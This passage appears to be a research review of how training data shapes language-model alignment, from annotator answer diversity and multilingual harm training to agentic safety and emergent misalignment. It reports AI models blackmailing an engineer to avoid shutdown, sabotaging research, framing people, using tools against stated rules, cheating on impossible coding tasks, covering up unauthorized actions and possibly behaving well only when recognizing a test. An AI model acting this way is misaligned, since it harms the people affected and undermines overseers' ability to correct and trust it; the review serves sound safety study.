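Recruiting more diverse annotators may not help much if most models give similar answers. Annotators usually choose among up to four answers that a model has generated independently. On Zhang and colleagues' prompts, a set of four contained a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average. The other 85 percent of the time, annotators with traditional values could not express that preference, no matter how many of them took part.

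As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets of four with a traditional answer to 60 percent, and the share with a security-minded answer from 30 to 53 percent.

The researchers then tested whether the more varied answers changed what a model learned. They took prompts from PRISM and used another model to simulate an annotator who always prefers one kind of value. They trained two Llama models on the resulting choices and compared them with the original models. Models trained on independently generated answers did little better than chance at expressing the preferred value, while those trained on the varied answers beat the original models roughly 70 to 90 percent of the time. PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, were much less useful than varied answers from a single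 model.

This is strong evidence that variety in the answers matters, but the annotators were simulated. Real people are less consistent than a model that always picks the more traditional answer. The same model also judged the results. Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment from real annotators in the five countries, but they didn't train a model on it in these experiments. They also didn't compare many judgments from one country with fewer from several, which is the choice a developer with a limited budget faces.

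### Training on harms that depend on culture

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples from several cultures. Native speakers of eight languages wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language and labeled each one "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, as with a request for help with suicide, or "local" if recognizing it required knowledge of a culture. One local example, in Filipino, is the question of why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education, which is harmful because the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out. The share of local prompts ranged from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino.

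The researchers used a model to expand a sample of these prompts into about 5,500 training examples, and mixed them with general-purpose data in six languages. After training with DPO, the model gave better answers to general questions and 54.7 percent fewer harmful answers to a set of English prompts translated into all six languages. On the prompts that native speakers had written, harmful answers fell by 79.0 percent in Arabic but only 32.1 percent in French. Harmful answers to local prompts in French increased, and the researchers don't know why.

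They also trained versions on only global or only local harms. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still harmful. Before training, about 26 percent of answers to local prompts and 36 percent of answers to global ones were harmful.

| Test prompts | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| Global | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

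Training on global harms alone removed more than half of the harmful answers to local prompts, so much of what a model learns about harm carries over. Training on local examples worked better even on global harms, perhaps because those examples were more varied. But training on both was no better than training on global harms alone, which is hard to explain if local examples are useful. With a simpler training method, the three versions differed much less, so the advantage of local examples may not be dependable.

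The prompts came from native speakers, but GPT-4 chose the better answer in each training pair and judged which test answers were harmful. Native speakers who checked a sample judged 56.7 percent of answers harmful before training and 30.5 percent after, about twice GPT-4's figures of 30.8 and 14.4 percent. The training clearly helped by either measure, but it taught the model to favor the kind of answer GPT-4 chose, which may not be what a Filipino would choose for a question about the Badjao.

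All six test languages were also in the training data. The researchers had prompts in Serbian and Filipino that they could have used to test languages absent from the safety training, but they left these out because the model they started from didn't support either language.

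## Safety training on conversations and behavior in agentic tasks

A language model can also face situations unlike those in its safety training when its users and their language stay the same. This happens if the training consisted of conversations and the model now handles email accounts, databases or payments. Behaving well in a conversation mostly requires recognizing and declining harmful requests, whereas in an agentic task the model may have to avoid a harmful action that nobody asked for.

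### The same request with and without tools

Some models that follow a rule as chatbots break it when they are given tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two models as chatbots and as agents with tools, using the same prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Both models followed every rule as chatbots but broke the rules at rates of up to 85 percent when they had tools, although nobody was trying to trick them.

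Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with requests for things like confidential patient records. All six sometimes used a tool to do what was asked and then refused the request in their final answer. In roughly 4,500 runs, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool. The models still acted and then refused in 219 of those runs, about 5 percent.

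Some of these cases are less contradictory than they sound. In most of the fields tested, any call to a tool that accesses sensitive data counted as forbidden, and only the model's last message counted as its answer. The 219 cases would therefore include a model that opened records it should have left alone, saw that they were private, and declined to share them.

Both studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether different training data would have prevented the problem.

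### What Claude 4's safety training left out

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's language model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of their safety training had been ordinary conversation without tool use.

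The researchers favor the explanation that the safety training had gaps, and that in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers also considered two other explanations. The safety training might have rewarded the bad behavior by accident, or the behavior might have spread from other training, such as coding. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that score well, reduced the misbehavior, which counts against both of these.

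Anthropic researchers reported a similar result in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. After safety training on chat-like prompts, their models behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic ones.

### Training on cases close to the test

One remedy was to train on the kind of situation where the model had failed. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the AI behaved well. For comparison, they built a dataset of conversations in which users ask the AI for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI in these conversations has no tools and makes no decisions of its own.

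The table shows how often each version misbehaved, averaged over three fictional tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the test, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, answers that discuss ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
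| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because all of its roughly 10,000 transcripts show an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test. The researchers got the better answers in the third row by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed the instructions before training. These answers more often explained why the harmful option was wrong.

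Kutasov and colleagues repeated a subset of these comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results. The drop from 15 to 3 percent therefore seems to come from the quality of the answers rather than the amount of data.

Quality mattered just as much for the advice data, and 3 million tokens were enough only when the answers were good. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. A model trained on answers without this rewriting misbehaved 19 percent of the time, hardly less than with no additional training.

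Nearly tripling the training cases that resembled the test also cut misbehavior from about 3 percent to about 1 percent, and the researchers expect that adding more would reduce it further.

### Results on a separate audit

On these three tests, training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases worked as well as training on the advice. Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated assessment, which is closer to external validation because they had not written the training cases to resemble it. Training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior on this assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior of the models they compared, including those trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like cases.

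This is the language-model result closest to the hospital group's problem. Extra training data from conversations improved scores on conversational tests but did little for behavior in agentic tasks. It also made the conversational tests less useful, since a model could now pass them without having become much safer.

The success of the advice data is weaker evidence for diversity. The advice came entirely from conversations, so its format was as narrow as that of the safety training that had failed. It also differed from the test-like cases in subject, in who faced the dilemma and in how carefully Claude had revised the answers. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because it taught the reasons for good behavior. That fits the results, but a cleaner test would use equally careful answers and the same number of tokens in both datasets, then compare the two models on the audit.

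Released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, a later model. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety data.

### Documents and stories

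Kutasov and colleagues also tried training models on text that contains no example conversations. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not written to resemble the tests.

Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent. A large mixture that emphasized stories more reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. These figures can't be compared with the 1 percent for advice, because they come from a different starting model and from the blackmail test alone.

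The gains carried over to a lighter version of the separate audit and lasted through further reinforcement learning. So training on documents and stories, like training on advice, improved not only the test score.

It is hard to tell whether the amount or the variety of the training data reduced the misbehavior. The blackmail rate kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens, but the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but it also added 30 million tokens. To keep the documents varied, the researchers had Claude list a hundred types of document and split them into several thousand subtypes before writing any. They did not report results for a collection with the same number of tokens but only a few types of document.

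The comparison model also skipped the document stage, and an experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests why this matters. The experiment used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's older models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that choose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same math and coding training and no safety training.

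On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In most tests of conversation, the versions trained on the two sets of documents performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the version trained without documents. In agentic tasks, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly. In these conversational and agentic tests, training on documents about well-behaved AIs had no clear advantage over training on documents about badly behaved ones, and any benefit may have come from covering the subject in either way.

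Anthropic and OpenAI used similar amounts of text, so the amount alone doesn't explain why Anthropic found a large effect on its agentic tests and OpenAI found none. Anthropic's documents were more varied and described a specific character for Claude, whereas OpenAI's all described AIs in similar fictional dilemmas. But the models, the tests and the later training also differed. OpenAI's researchers call their results preliminary and say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

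Documents may do more when safety training follows them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about different sets of principles and then fine-tuned them on identical examples. The models could end up with different values, depending on which principles their documents covered. A model's earlier training therefore partly determines how far, and in what direction, it generalizes from a fixed set of examples. Similarly, toxicity training in English transferred best to the languages that pretraining had already linked to English.

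### Adding tools to the same conversations

Anthropic's most direct test of variety started from conversations in which users make harmful requests. Kutasov and colleagues left the requests unchanged but added tool descriptions and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools weren't useful for the requests, and a human user was always present, so the conversations were still quite unlike the agentic tests.

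The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train versions of the model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, some on the original conversations alone and some on a mix of the original and altered ones. Scores on the agentic tests improved faster with the mix. The added variety probably caused the gain, since the underlying requests were the same and the researchers compared the models throughout training.

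The effect was modest. The results section of *Teaching Claude Why* calls the improvement "small but significant", though the introduction describes the reduction in misbehavior as substantial. The experiment also changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. Still, the result suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit of new situations with little extra work, by varying the setting of examples it already has.

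### Good behavior learned from health questions alone

Training in a single field can also improve behavior in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5 percent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. They compared it with a model trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing power.

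In one version, the conversations covered twelve fields, including law, education and engineering. The model trained on them did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved on a test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers had not specifically trained it to behave well when using tools.

In another version, all the added conversations were about health. The model trained on them did better on 17 of 19 tests, by an average of 11.3 points. One test used programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and the model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

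The health result is strong evidence that narrow data can be enough to improve behavior broadly, but it does not show that variety is useless. Both versions replaced the same share of the data, but their averages cover different sets of tests, so the 11.3 points for health can't be compared with the 9.1 for twelve fields. The researchers also did not report what happens when the share of health conversations rises from 5 percent to a higher level, such as 20 percent.

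To check whether the conversations alone were responsible, the researchers trained another model on the same multi-field conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten tests, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven. As with Anthropic's rewritten advice, the training's standard for a good answer mattered more than the situations in the data.

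### When narrow training spreads too far

Bad behavior can also spread from narrow training data to unrelated situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated messages, such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other narrow datasets, such as risky financial advice, have the same effect.

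Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several public models on narrow datasets, including one of bad financial advice. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions. Changing the training schedule didn't produce a model that learned the bad financial advice equally well but stayed much safer on unrelated questions.

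In one comparison, they trained two models on the same chemistry questions from a public forum, one with the highest-rated answer to each question and the other with the lowest-rated. The low-rated answers did more damage, but even the high-rated ones made the model behave worse in general, so bad examples can't be the whole explanation. Some of the harm may come from catastrophic forgetting of the earlier safety training, which even harmless new data can cause.

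The damage also spreads unevenly. In one set of results, average harmlessness scores for different questions ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100. The models' internal responses to the questions before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in later scores, so the damage depends partly on how the original model represents each question.

OpenAI found an internal pattern that becomes more active when a model misbehaves in this way. Strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The pattern resembles the neurons that promoted toxic words in many languages at once. If a model uses one internal pattern in many situations, training on a narrow dataset that changes the pattern will affect the model's behavior in all of them.

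Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their reinforcement learning on good traits protects against this. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through that training and one from before any reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in each score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training on good traits |
|---|---|---|
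| Health questions | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Health questions from professionals | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about the model's goals and behavior | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage outside medicine was much smaller in the second. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given similar protection, since the first model had no reinforcement learning.

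These results don't support a simple rule about how far the effects of narrow training data spread. Training on conversations about refusing harmful requests did not improve Claude 4's behavior with tools enough, while training on insecure code changed how models answered questions unrelated to code. One possible reason is that a safety-trained model already gives good answers to most prompts, so training on more of them changes little, while a dataset full of harmful answers contradicts its existing behavior and forces a larger change. Consistent with this, training Claude Sonnet 4 on ordinary good answers to test-like cases, which were the kind it already gave, had only a small effect. No experiment here tested this explanation directly.

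### How far the results apply to current models

Most of Anthropic's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, or the pretrained models behind them, all from 2025. Anthropic has applied the new methods to every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the agentic misbehavior tests. So Claude no longer has the original gap, which arose when its safety training was almost all conversation. But Anthropic changed much else between those models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

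The problem has persisted even though models pass those tests. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies of leading models from several developers misbehaving in agentic settings, such as by sabotaging code or assisting fraud. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) also mentions real incidents, including AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

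Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This view is more pessimistic than the one Kutasov and colleagues, also at Anthropic, expressed seven months earlier, and it draws on experience with newer models.

Other recent work is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is consistent with Lindsey, because a method can reduce deception across several tests and still leave the model's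 character unchanged in other respects.

Newer models are also harder to test. Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. Later models may have been trained on text about it, and a model that recognizes the scenario might behave well in the test but not in a real company's email system.
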